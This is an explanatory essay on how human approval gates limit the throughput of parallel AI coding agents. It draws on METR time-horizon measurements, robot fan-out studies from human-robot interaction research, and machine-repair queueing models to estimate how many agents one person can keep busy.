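# Parallel AI agents and the limits of human approval

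## Gates, unattended agents and what is being compared

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by using tools to read files and run commands, then choosing each next step based on the results. Software is the largest field for agents so far. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, found that software engineering made up nearly half of a sample of nearly a million agent actions. Many agents stop at certain points until a person approves the next step. This keeps the person in charge, but the agent has to wait for someone who can read only so many requests in an hour and who goes home in the evening. Agents that need no approval avoid both limits. However, removing the approval step changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change lets the agents get more done.

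### One developer's day

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. A developer running one agent this way reads and approves a command, and soon has another to read. Each of these stops is a *gate*, a point at which an agent's work may not continue, or may not take effect, until someone or something approves it. A *gated agent* is one that must pass human gates while it works. The requests in this example are *blocking requests*, because the agent does nothing until the developer answers. With a *non-blocking request*, the agent carries on with other work while it waits.

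After lunch the developer opens five agents, each with its own task and its own copy of the code, and lets them edit files freely. They now stop only when they need help. An agent's *neglect time* is how long it can usefully run before it needs a person. The term comes from research on people who supervise robots. *Interaction time* is how long the person spends on one request, including the time to switch to it and recall what that agent was doing. Together they limit the *fan-out*, the number of agents one person can keep busy. While the developer answers a question about the database, two other agents stop and wait. The developer could also use *batching*, which means letting requests pile up and deciding them in one sitting or with one decision.

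At five the developer writes a list of tasks, puts ten agents into sandboxes where a bad command can do little damage, switches off the approval prompts and leaves. These are *unattended agents*, which run to the end of their tasks with nobody watching or answering. A *fleet* is several agents running at the same time for one person or organisation, so the afternoon's five gated agents were also a fleet. By morning the developer has a queue of *pull requests*, proposed sets of code changes that someone reviews before merging them into the project. The project's tests have already rejected some of them. An *automatic check* accepts or rejects work without a person, and can be a test like these, a proof checker or a score.

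Osmani (2026), in *The future of agentic coding*, calls the morning's role "conductor" and the night's role "orchestrator". A conductor is busy nearly all the time the agent is working, while an orchestrator writes the task description at the start, reviews the work at the end and does little in between. Osmani concludes that one orchestrator can manage more total work. The essay surveys products and reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how much more.

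### Four places for a gate

Some gates come before the work starts. Jules, Google's coding agent, writes a plan and carries it out in the background once the user approves it. That single approval covers all the work up to the finished change.

The morning's approvals were gates at each action. Such gates suit short tasks better than long ones because the number of approvals grows with the number of steps. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and in 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because the model that classified the records sometimes labeled actions as involving a human when none was involved.

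An agent can also raise a gate itself, by stopping to ask. For interactive Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had Claude sort half a million completed turns by the reason for stopping. In 35% of cases the agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches, in 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, in 13% to clarify a vague request and in 12% to get missing credentials or access. Only 11% were requests for approval or confirmation. So switching off permission prompts leaves most of these stops in place. Some would go away if the developer wrote a better brief or handed over the credentials beforehand, but a choice between two designs may not even come into view until the work is half done. (People also interrupt agents unasked. An interruption is not a gate, since the agent was not waiting for it.)

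The last place for a gate is at the finished result. GitHub's Copilot agent works alone in a temporary environment, opens a pull request and asks for review. OpenAI's Codex likewise presents its changes for the user to merge. Such an agent is still unattended in the sense above, because it finishes the work on its own before anyone is asked to approve it.

### Throughput and the factors a gate reduces

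*Throughput* is finished and accepted work per unit of calendar time. For any day or week it breaks into four factors:

throughput = agents running at once × hours they run × work per running hour × share of the work accepted

An agent waiting at a gate does not count as running. "Agents running at once" is therefore an average over the hours being compared, so five open agents may average only three running. Work can be measured in any unit that stays the same across the comparison, such as tasks of one kind or hours of skilled human labour.

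| Where the gate stands | What waits | Factor it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | The next task | Agents running at once, if tasks are short and need frequent starts; hours, once the approved tasks run out |
| At each action | The agent, again and again | Agents running at once; hours, because everything stops when the person leaves |
| At questions the agent raises | The agent, at unpredictable moments | The same two, usually by less, though one question at seven in the evening can cost a whole night |
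| At the finished result | The work | Share accepted within the period |

Unlike the other gates, review of finished work can limit throughput without stopping the agents. If a fleet produces twenty pull requests a day and the reviewers can get through six, the accepted share is at most 30%, however good the code is. Doubling the fleet doubles the number of running agents but halves the accepted share, so throughput stays the same. The result gate also blocks work whenever the next task builds on an unmerged change.

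Gates affect work per running hour less than they affect the other factors. They can even raise it, when a person catches a mistake after ten minutes that would otherwise have wasted three hours of running. For the same reason, gates tend to raise the accepted share. Removing gates loses these benefits, and any fair comparison has to count that loss.

The *autonomy premium* is the extra throughput of unattended agents over gated agents using the same model. The model must be the same because a better one would raise throughput with or without gates. The number of people should also stay fixed, or an organisation could close the gap by hiring more approvers.

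Suppose that on one day the developer supervises agents for eight hours, with three running on average, and 80% of the work is good enough to merge. On another day, ten unattended agents run for sixteen hours, and 50% is good enough. If each agent does the same amount of work per hour on both days, the second day produces (10/3) × (16/8) × (0.5/0.8), or about 4.2 times as much mergeable work. Having more agents multiplies the output by 3.3 and running them longer doubles it, while the lower accepted share reduces the result by more than a third. With other assumptions, the hours could easily matter more than the number of agents.

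Task length is not a factor in this product, but it can affect every factor. A model that can handle longer tasks may have a longer neglect time, which lets one person keep more agents running. It may also keep a fleet busy until morning on a list of tasks that would otherwise be finished by nine in the evening. Its success rate on tasks of a given length also affects the accepted share. These indirect effects are a large part of why people disagree about the importance of task length.

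### Time horizon, running time and neglect time

The usual measure of task length is the *time horizon*: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which introduced it in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Then it runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In the standard version the curve has the form

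p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the agent's predicted chance of success, b the steepness of the curve and h the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b). With b = 1 it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. That gap matters for unattended work, where a coin-flip success rate means a lot of discarded pull requests.

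The time horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes a human. People often read it as the length of time an agent can run alone, a reading METR flatly rejects on its page. Agents usually finish in much less time than a human would. METR says they work several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, but gives no exact figure because speed varies with the provider and the set-up. An agent that works four times as fast as a person would finish a forty-hour task in ten hours, so if it started at five in the evening, it would be done by three in the morning.

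Neglect time depends on the gates as well as on the model. The same model with the same horizon has a neglect time of perhaps a minute if it needs approval for every command, and a whole night if it needs none. Anthropic noted in February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, while the median uninterrupted stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. It warned that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the horizon measures task difficulty in an idealised test, while the Claude Code figure measures elapsed time with real users who answer, interrupt and set the permissions.

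METR's definition also separates length from quantity. Its tasks are units of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them out. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A large fleet of agents with a modest time horizon can get through the maths problems but not the debugging.

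Running more copies of an agent also does not always help when a task is too hard. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts by the same agent help mainly with the tasks that had mixed results, and only if someone or something can pick out the good attempt.

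### The latest value and how far to trust it

METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits its figures to the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Early in the year, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours.

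Cotra, who works at METR, also gave the 95% interval for that estimate, 5.3 to 66 hours. The old set of tasks had too few long ones to tell strong models apart, and METR marked everything above 16 hours as unreliable. The new set adds much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of their human times are estimates, so the work week is only a rough figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a forty-hour horizon could be anything from about 17 to 92 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

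The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

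The horizon's omissions matter more for throughput. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. The human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. The November update added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

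The gap looks wider still on everyday work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, all at 80% success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the company figures as 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam converted scores from a different capability index to get the METR figures, so the exact multiples may be unreliable. The finding that horizons are shorter on everyday work is more believable, since METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

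For the developer with ten agents running overnight, the share of work accepted depends on the tasks. Well-specified changes with good tests resemble METR's original suite. When the tasks are half-formed product ideas, which are unlike that suite, a work-week horizon does little to predict how many of the resulting pull requests anyone will want to merge.

### The question

What an organisation should do about its gates depends on whether the autonomy premium comes mostly from longer tasks, from running many agents at once, or from running at all hours. If it comes mostly from the hours, a night shift to answer requests could recover much of the gain and keep the gates. If it comes mostly from parallel running, the organisation would need to work on fan-out by making requests rarer, faster to answer or easier to batch. Neither remedy would help much if the gain depends on long tasks that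 an agent can finish only when nobody makes it stop. Ordinary automation complicates all three cases, because scripts and scheduled test runs ran in parallel and overnight long before language models could write code.

The three sources are also hard to separate because they multiply. Running for sixteen hours adds more for a fleet of ten than for a single agent, so any division of the credit depends on how one treats that overlap. The size of the gain also depends on the gated setup used for comparison. Almost any unattended fleet shows an enormous gain over the developer's morning, with one agent and a click for every command. The afternoon is a harder test, and how hard depends on how many agents one person can keep busy.

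## How many agents one person can keep busy

Researchers in robotics worked on this problem in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to run several robots at once. Their answer starts from a single robot. It works alone for its neglect time, then the operator attends to it for the interaction time, and the cycle starts again. One robot therefore takes up this share of the operator's time:

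attention demand = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

If every robot takes the same share, the number that fits into one person's time is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

Suppose a coding agent can run for 20 minutes before it needs the developer, who then spends 4 minutes reading its question, recalling the task and answering. The agent takes 4 of every 24 minutes, or one sixth of the developer's time, so the fan-out is 6. While the first agent runs, the developer can spend 4 minutes on each of five others and get back to the first just as it needs help.

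The fan-out depends only on the ratio of the two times. Doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes or halving the interaction time to 2 minutes raises it to 11. These figures are best cases, because the formula assumes identical agents on unrelated tasks, requests that never arrive together, and a developer who responds at once and takes no breaks.

### Neglect time and activity time

The formula comes from *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003), which uses "interaction effort" instead of the interaction time in the version above. Most of that effort is thinking, which an observer can't time. The paper defines neglect time by plotting a robot's effectiveness against the time since the user last paid attention to it. Effectiveness falls over time, and neglect time ends when it reaches the lowest level the user will accept. Neglect time is therefore longer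 when the user has lower standards or the robot is in easier surroundings.

Olsen and Goodrich split the interaction into four parts: choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into a command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. They thought working out the situation would probably set the final limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. Software can choose the next robot for the user, but the user still has to understand that robot's situation, and may take longer to do so because the reason for the choice isn't obvious.

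They also warned that increasing neglect time can take more effort than it saves. A robot that takes instructions in formal logic might run alone for a long time, but the user could spend all the time saved writing the instructions. Writing a very detailed brief for a coding agent carries the same risk.

A year later, Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, replaced neglect time with *activity time*. This is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command, until it stops, finishes or receives another command:

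fan-out = activity time / interaction time

activity time = O × interaction time + neglect time

O is the share of the interaction during which the robot is also working. A car moves the whole time the driver is steering, so O is 1. Its neglect time is close to zero, which gives a fan-out of about 1. A factory robot stands still during a day of setup, so O is 0, and it then runs for days or months, so its fan-out is very high.

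When O is 1, this reduces to the 2003 formula and gives 6 for the coding example. When O is 0, it gives 5. Gated agents that make blocking requests are closer to the case where O is 0. The developer can still have six open, but one is always waiting while the developer deals with it, so only five are running.

Olsen and Wood made the change because their first attempt to measure neglect time had failed. They had put a simulated robot in a random place with a random goal and timed how long it kept going. These times were consistently longer than people actually left robots alone. In videos, users steered robots away from dead ends before they got stuck, and set short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones.

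### The robot races

To test the formula, Olsen and Wood had people search a hidden maze for ten targets with 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use. Users controlled every robot the same way, by dragging a marker to where it should go. The "simple" robot stopped at the first obstacle. The "bounce" robot got around small obstacles but not dead ends, and the "plan" robot worked out a path around anything within range of its sensors. The program counted the moving robots at regular intervals, and the average count was the measured fan-out. Some early volunteers had collected their money without trying very hard, so the main tests were races with cash prizes, with eight people in each group.

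| Robot | Share of maze blocked | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

More capable robots and easier mazes both let one person keep more robots moving. The last column tests the formula using interaction effort, calculated as activity time divided by fan-out. All the robots had the same controls, so their interaction effort should be the same if the formula is right. The differences between robot types were not statistically significant in either maze. This result is consistent with the formula but doesn't confirm it, because nobody measured interaction time directly.

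In another competition, the participants had smaller screens and had to scroll around the maze. This worse interface raised interaction effort by 46% for the simple robots and by about a quarter for the other two types. It also reduced the fan-out of the plan robots, the number one person could keep busy, by about a fifth, from 5.11 to 3.97.

The last competition varied the robots' speed. Tripling the speed of the simple robots cut their fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, because a faster robot reaches the next obstacle and needs help sooner. One person could no longer keep even one robot moving all the time. But the total distance covered barely changed, since fan-out multiplied by speed was 7.6, 7.3 and 8.0 at the three speeds. This follows from the formula. Once the person is fully occupied, total output equals the work a robot does between two interactions divided by the interaction time, and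 speed cancels out. For the bounce robots, however, the product rose from 13 to 24 at five times the speed, partly because interaction effort fell when fewer robots were active.

Coding agents that wait for human approval should behave similarly. A faster model adds little once the developer has no attention left, unless it also does more work after each answer from the developer.

### Decay, waiting and lost awareness

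A robot can lose effectiveness before its neglect time runs out, though the simple formula treats it as fully effective until then. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) measured this decline. Forty students steered simulated robots but had to turn to a second robot or a set of arithmetic problems for fixed periods. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots that followed a list of waypoints worked at about 40% of capacity, while those directed by joystick or one junction at a time were at or near zero.

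A robot's performance may keep falling after the person returns, until they understand its situation. Because of this delay, the person has to return before the robot reaches the lowest acceptable level, and must choose between visiting a few robots often and letting more of them run at a lower standard.

Crandall and colleagues extended fan-out to mixed teams. Each robot's neglect time has to be long enough for the person to deal with all the others. Suppose five agents can each run for 20 minutes without help, a sixth needs help every 5 minutes, and each interaction takes 4 minutes. Serving the first five takes 20 minutes, so the sixth will spend most of its time waiting, which an average over the six would not show.

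Researchers tested such predictions by using timings from 13 people to predict how fast 24 others would complete a search with three robots. The predictions were close, except in complicated mazes with robots that needed a lot of help, where people finished sooner than predicted. They placed the robots in different regions and ignored any that had nothing to do nearby.

A larger correction came from Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, who added the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention:

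fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

A vehicle waits either because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In one experiment, twelve people each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. On average, an interaction lasted 81.5 seconds, a wait in the queue 35 seconds, and a problem the operator had missed 263.7 seconds. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. If the developer in the earlier example takes 6 minutes on average to notice that an agent has stopped, the fan-out drops from 6 to 3.

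The 36% loss occurred with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators no longer had to approve each action, but they still had to notice when a plan needed changing. Operators did badly with a version that suggested improvements to the schedule, because they kept adjusting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

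The corrected formula may also overcorrect. It counts the time a vehicle waits unnoticed as work for the operator, although the operator is free during that time and could be helping another vehicle. It also doesn't isolate the time lost to switching, because the software recorded when an operator turned to a drone but not when the operator had understood what was wrong with it.

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared four ways of predicting fan-out with what people managed. Twelve participants used two, four, six or eight robots to fetch objects from a maze, and lost any robot still inside after eight minutes. They did best with four to six robots. The number of objects fetched levelled off beyond six robots, and people lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four.

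None of the four methods predicted this consistently. The basic formula gave a higher fan-out the more robots a person already had, because neglect time grew with the team. People with eight robots let them run to their goals, which were also further away, instead of repeatedly interfering as people with two did. The version that included waiting time gave steadier estimates, but they were too low. The same problem should arise when measuring neglect time for a developer with a single agent, because a developer with nothing else to do will interrupt more.

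Keeping more robots active does not always get more done, either. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010) gave six bomb-searching robots to people working alone or in pairs. People working alone kept 3.47 robots active, while those in pairs kept 2.19 each. People working alone found 5 bombs on average, against 3.56 per person in the pairs, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. There were only five buildings to search, so extra robots had little to do. Similarly, a developer with only three independent tasks gains nothing from being able to run six agents at once.

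### What the person believes about the robot

The users who cut their robots' runs short in 2004 showed that neglect time depends on both how long a robot can cope and how long the person thinks it can. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. In its model, the robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the fan-out a person achieves falls further below that limit as the gap between the robot's ability and the person's belief about it grows. In the paper's study, the two most common models overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate.

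Underestimating or overestimating how long the 20-minute agent can work alone reduces the number of agents a developer keeps busy. A developer who thinks it can work alone for only 8 minutes returns after 8, so each agent needs the developer for 4 of every 12 minutes and the fan-out is 3. A developer who thinks it can work alone for 40 minutes leaves each agent idle for 20. With six agents open, only about 3.3 are then active on average, including any the developer is dealing with.

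Measuring the two times separately takes a special set-up. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes an escape-room game in which the player sends simulated robots to fetch keys and open locks before time runs out. At each interaction, the player estimates how long the robot will work alone. The player then sees a countdown and the planned path but can't watch the robot. Because the robots' speed and distances are known, the program can calculate how long each could actually have worked alone. It also counts the active robots every second.

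A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), found that the new model was also more accurate in a second setting. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports the same over three experiments and concludes that the number of robots a person can run depends on how well the person's attention matches the robots' ability, not on autonomy alone. An operator who commands whole groups can run more robots, but sees less of each one and has less control over it. This evidence comes mainly from one circle of researchers using their own games, so it still needs testing elsewhere.

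By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, found in simulation that the largest team a person could handle always equaled or exceeded the fan-out estimate. That maximum depended on how much the neglect and interaction times varied and on the order in which the person served the robots. But a simulated person who follows a scheduling rule is unlikely to forget a robot or misjudge it, and those seem to be the serious mistakes with real operators.

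### From robots to coding agents

The robots in these experiments usually slowed down or stood still when neglected. A neglected coding agent may also stop to ask a question, but it may instead finish its task or continue unnoticed in the wrong direction.

The robot results apply best to agents that stop to ask. A notification can alert the developer at once, which ought to cut the unnoticed waiting that hurt the drone operators' performance so much, but it probably won't remove the problem. Crandall and Cummings used a display that showed a warning next to each robot that needed something, and people still got worse at picking the right robot as the number of robots grew. A notification also doesn't remind the developer what the agent was doing.

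When an agent runs until its task is finished, interaction time grows along with neglect time, because the developer has a whole result to review. Anthropic gives 45 seconds as the median uninterrupted stretch in Claude Code. If each stop takes 15 seconds of the developer's time, the fan-out is 4. If an agent instead works for two hours and the developer then needs 40 minutes to review the change and set the next task, the fan-out is still 4, although the neglect time is 160 times as long. The second developer is interrupted far less often but cannot keep any more agents busy. Longer tasks raise fan-out only if review time grows more slowly than running time.

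The formula is hardest to apply to agents that go wrong without anyone noticing. Olsen and Goodrich described a robot that closes in on its target quickly while heading into a dead end, so it looks effective while actually setting itself back. Similarly, a coding agent that has misread a requirement can go on writing code for hours. The escape-room game counts any active robot as effective, and counting coding agents this way would give too high a number. The loss shows up later, when reviewers accept a smaller share of the work. Developers can also easily form wrong beliefs here, for instance by mistaking a time horizon for a safe running time.

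The formula also fails when the neglect time is longer than the working day. The robot experiments lasted minutes or at most a few hours, with the operator at the screen throughout. For an agent that runs for sixteen hours overnight and then needs 40 minutes of attention, the formula gives a fan-out of 25, but this assumes that the developer spends those sixteen hours attending to the other 24 agents. In an eight-hour day the developer can attend to only twelve. The limit would also be twelve if each agent ran for two hours and needed the same 40 minutes of review. Overnight agents can therefore bring a gain only if each one produces a larger result than a two-hour agent does, and only if 40 minutes is enough to review sixteen hours of an agent's work.

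## What happens when several agents wait for the same person

An agent that runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the developer's time has a fan-out of 6, but only if six such agents take turns perfectly. In practice, one agent may stop after 3 minutes and another after 50, and an answer can take 30 seconds or 15 minutes. Sometimes three agents stop at once and two have to wait. At other times all six are running and the developer has nothing to answer. Six agents therefore get fewer answers than the formula implies, and adding a seventh still increases the total.

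### The machine-repair model

Queueing theory has a standard model for this, taken from factories, in which one repairman looks after a fixed number of machines. Each machine runs until it breaks down, then waits for the repairman to fix it. *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications* (Sztrik, 2001) treats this as a *finite-source queue*, in which requests come from a limited number of sources and a source that is already waiting sends no more. Agents that make blocking requests behave like the machines, and the developer is the repairman.

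The model's main result is the share of time the developer is busy. Let N be the number of agents and r the neglect time divided by the interaction time, here 20/4 = 5. If both times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and a few are very long, then

share of time busy = 1 − (r^N / N!) / (1 + r + r²/2! + … + r^N / N!)

The lecture notes *Machine-repairmen problem* derive this by tracking how many machines (here, agents) are running. Over a long period, the number of running agents rises from k − 1 to k as often as it falls back. While some agents are stopped, the developer restarts one every 4 minutes on average. While k agents are running, there are on average k stops every 20 minutes among them. The system therefore spends 5/k times as long with k agents running as with k − 1. The developer is free only when all N agents are running, so the formula subtracts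 the share of time when that is true from 1 to get the share of time the developer is busy.

For three agents the terms are 1, 5, 12.5 and 20.8, which add up to 39.3. All three agents are running 20.8/39.3 = 53% of the time, so the developer is busy for the other 47%. A developer who never paused could give 15 four-minute answers an hour, so one who is busy 47% of the time gives about 7.1.

| Agents open | Answers per hour | Added by the last agent | Agents running on average | Minutes stopped per request | Share of time stopped | Developer busy |
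|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 22% | 47% |
| 6 | 12.1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 9.7 | 33% | 81% |
| 9 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 17.4 | 47% | 96% |
| 12 | 14.9 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 28.2 | 58% | 99.7% |

With perfect timing, six agents would get all 15 answers the developer can give in an hour. With irregular timing they get 12.1, and each request stops an agent for an average of 9.7 minutes, 5.7 in the queue and 4 while the developer deals with it. The developer still has no requests to answer 19% of the time. Doubling the number of agents to twelve raises output by only 23%. Each agent then spends more time stopped than running, and the twelfth adds about one answer every fourteen hours.

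Adding agents can't raise the total above 15 answers an hour, or the average number running at once above five. The limit of five is r, and it caps how much a gated setup can gain from running agents in parallel. Agents that run unattended don't have this limit while they work.

Making the agents stop at more regular intervals would not help while the length of the answers stays this irregular. The lecture notes show that the running times then affect the result only through their average. Less variation in the answering times would help. If every answer took exactly 4 minutes, six agents would get about 12.8 answers an hour instead of 12.1. Reaching the full 15 would also require exactly constant running times. Sztrik gives the largest number of agents that could then run without ever delaying each other, which matches the fan-out formula.

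### A busy person and a shared queue

The table assumes, probably wrongly, that the developer answers just as fast and as well at 99.7% busy as at 17%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents would keep the developer busy 60% of the time and five would keep them busy 72% of the time, so by that standard the sensible number is four or five. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models people handling cases that an AI system passes on to them, also assumes constant speed and accuracy. It suggests extending the model to include fatigue, since a growing backlog could make people slower or less accurate.

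Agents wait less when several people share one queue. In the lecture notes' example, 60 machines each run for two days on average and then need half a day of repair. If ten repairmen each look after their own six machines, an average of 35.3 are running. If all ten work from one queue, 39.7 are running, close to the maximum of 40. But a developer who answers a question from a colleague's agent has to work out what the task is about. If that made each answer take about an eighth longer, the 12% gain would disappear.

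### Requests that do not stop the agent

If agents keep working after they send a request, they also keep sending new ones. A different model then applies, in which requests arrive at the same average rate however long the queue is. Four agents that each send a request every 20 minutes send 12 an hour. A developer who can answer 15 an hour can handle that, but each request waits 16 minutes on average, compared with 2.6 minutes if agents stop until they get an answer. In return, all four agents keep running, as long as they have other useful work. Six agents would send 18 requests an hour, so the backlog would grow by three an hour, or about 24 over a working day.

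*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses a queue of this kind, with several operators, to judge whether human oversight is real. It compares the expected wait with the time in which an action can still be reversed. If the wait is longer, the organisation has to add operators, send them fewer cases or block that kind of action. If no operator can respond in time, *SARC* requires the system to treat the action as denied. *Queue & AI* (2026) applies a similar model to finished work. An AI draft takes almost no human time to produce, but someone has to review it, and if the reviewer misses an error, the task may come back for rework.

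### Which request to answer first

The simplest rule is to answer requests in the order they arrive, but a short request can then wait behind a long one. Mau and Dolan's *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* gives an example in which two robots stop at the same moment. One needs 10 minutes of help and the other needs 5. If the operator starts with the longer job, the robots are stopped for 10 and 15 minutes, or 25 in total. Starting with the shorter job cuts the total to 20.

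Their own rule favours short jobs but also considers when each one arrived. Compared with handling jobs in order of arrival, it reduced the time robots spent stopped in simulations by about 30% when jobs were similar in length and by 54% when lengths varied widely. With jobs of about 5, 25 or 45 time units, the operator dealt with 11.1 robots within one neglect time, up from 6.6.

That last comparison overstates how well the rule would work over a whole day. The operator helps more robots early on by putting off the long jobs, which Mau and Dolan note may wait a very long time. If answers take 4 minutes on average, no order lets the developer answer more than 15 questions an hour for long, because the difficult ones have to be answered eventually. A better order can only get agents running again sooner. For the six agents in the table, it could recover at most part of the gap between 12.1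 and 15.

Some requests are also more urgent than others. If all requests take equally long to answer, the best order is by cost of delay, highest first. If answer times also differ, the rule Smith published in 1956 is to divide each request's cost of delay by the time it takes to answer, and to start with the highest result. This order gives the lowest total cost of delay when all the requests are already waiting and only the person can resolve them.

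The Carnegie Mellon thesis *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the order in which a person answers requests also affects how large a team they can manage. A related conference paper, *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau and Dolan, 2007), reports that simulated robots surveyed an area much faster when the operator prioritised requests that would get robots working alone again sooner, instead of taking requests in order of arrival. Both treat fan-out as a lower bound on the largest team one person can manage. This is compatible with the queue model, in which irregular timing makes six agents do worse than the formula predicts. Irregular timing reduces what each agent gets done, but the same irregularity leaves the person with free time that a seventh or eighth agent can use. The number of agents one person can manage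 therefore depends on how much waiting the organisation will accept.

Real people benefit less from a computed order than simulated people do. Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, had 30 people search for disaster victims with eight simulated robots that kept failing and took varying amounts of time to fix. The display either listed every failed robot or showed one at a time, in order of arrival or with the quickest repair first. People found about as many victims, and their robots travelled about as far, with all three displays, although quickest-first should in theory have done best. People with the full list missed slightly more victims who had appeared on camera, 15 against 13 with quickest-first. Lewis and colleagues suggest that switching to a task takes more effort when someone else has chosen the moment. A tool that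 shows a developer one agent's question at a time may have the same drawback.

### Whether an agent should ask at all

All these models take the requests as given, but an agent that lacks some information can often find it without asking the developer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents working for one person. One is building a sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and asks whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The answer to either question might already be in the project's tests or issue history, but looking for it takes time and may turn up nothing.

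In their model, each agent has one task that is missing one piece of information, and some work that does not need that information. In each period, an agent can search the records, do the other work or wait. It can also submit a question, continue while the question is open, and withdraw it if a search succeeds first. In each period, the person is available with probability a and answers at most one question. The aim is to minimise the total penalty for task delays, searches, the interruption each question causes and the time the person spends on each answer.

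Every failed search makes it less likely that the records hold the answer at all. Let p be the initial probability that they do, and α the probability that one search finds it if so. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. An agent that has asked its question and has no other work should keep searching while the person is away, as long as

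q(k) × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period / a) > cost of a search

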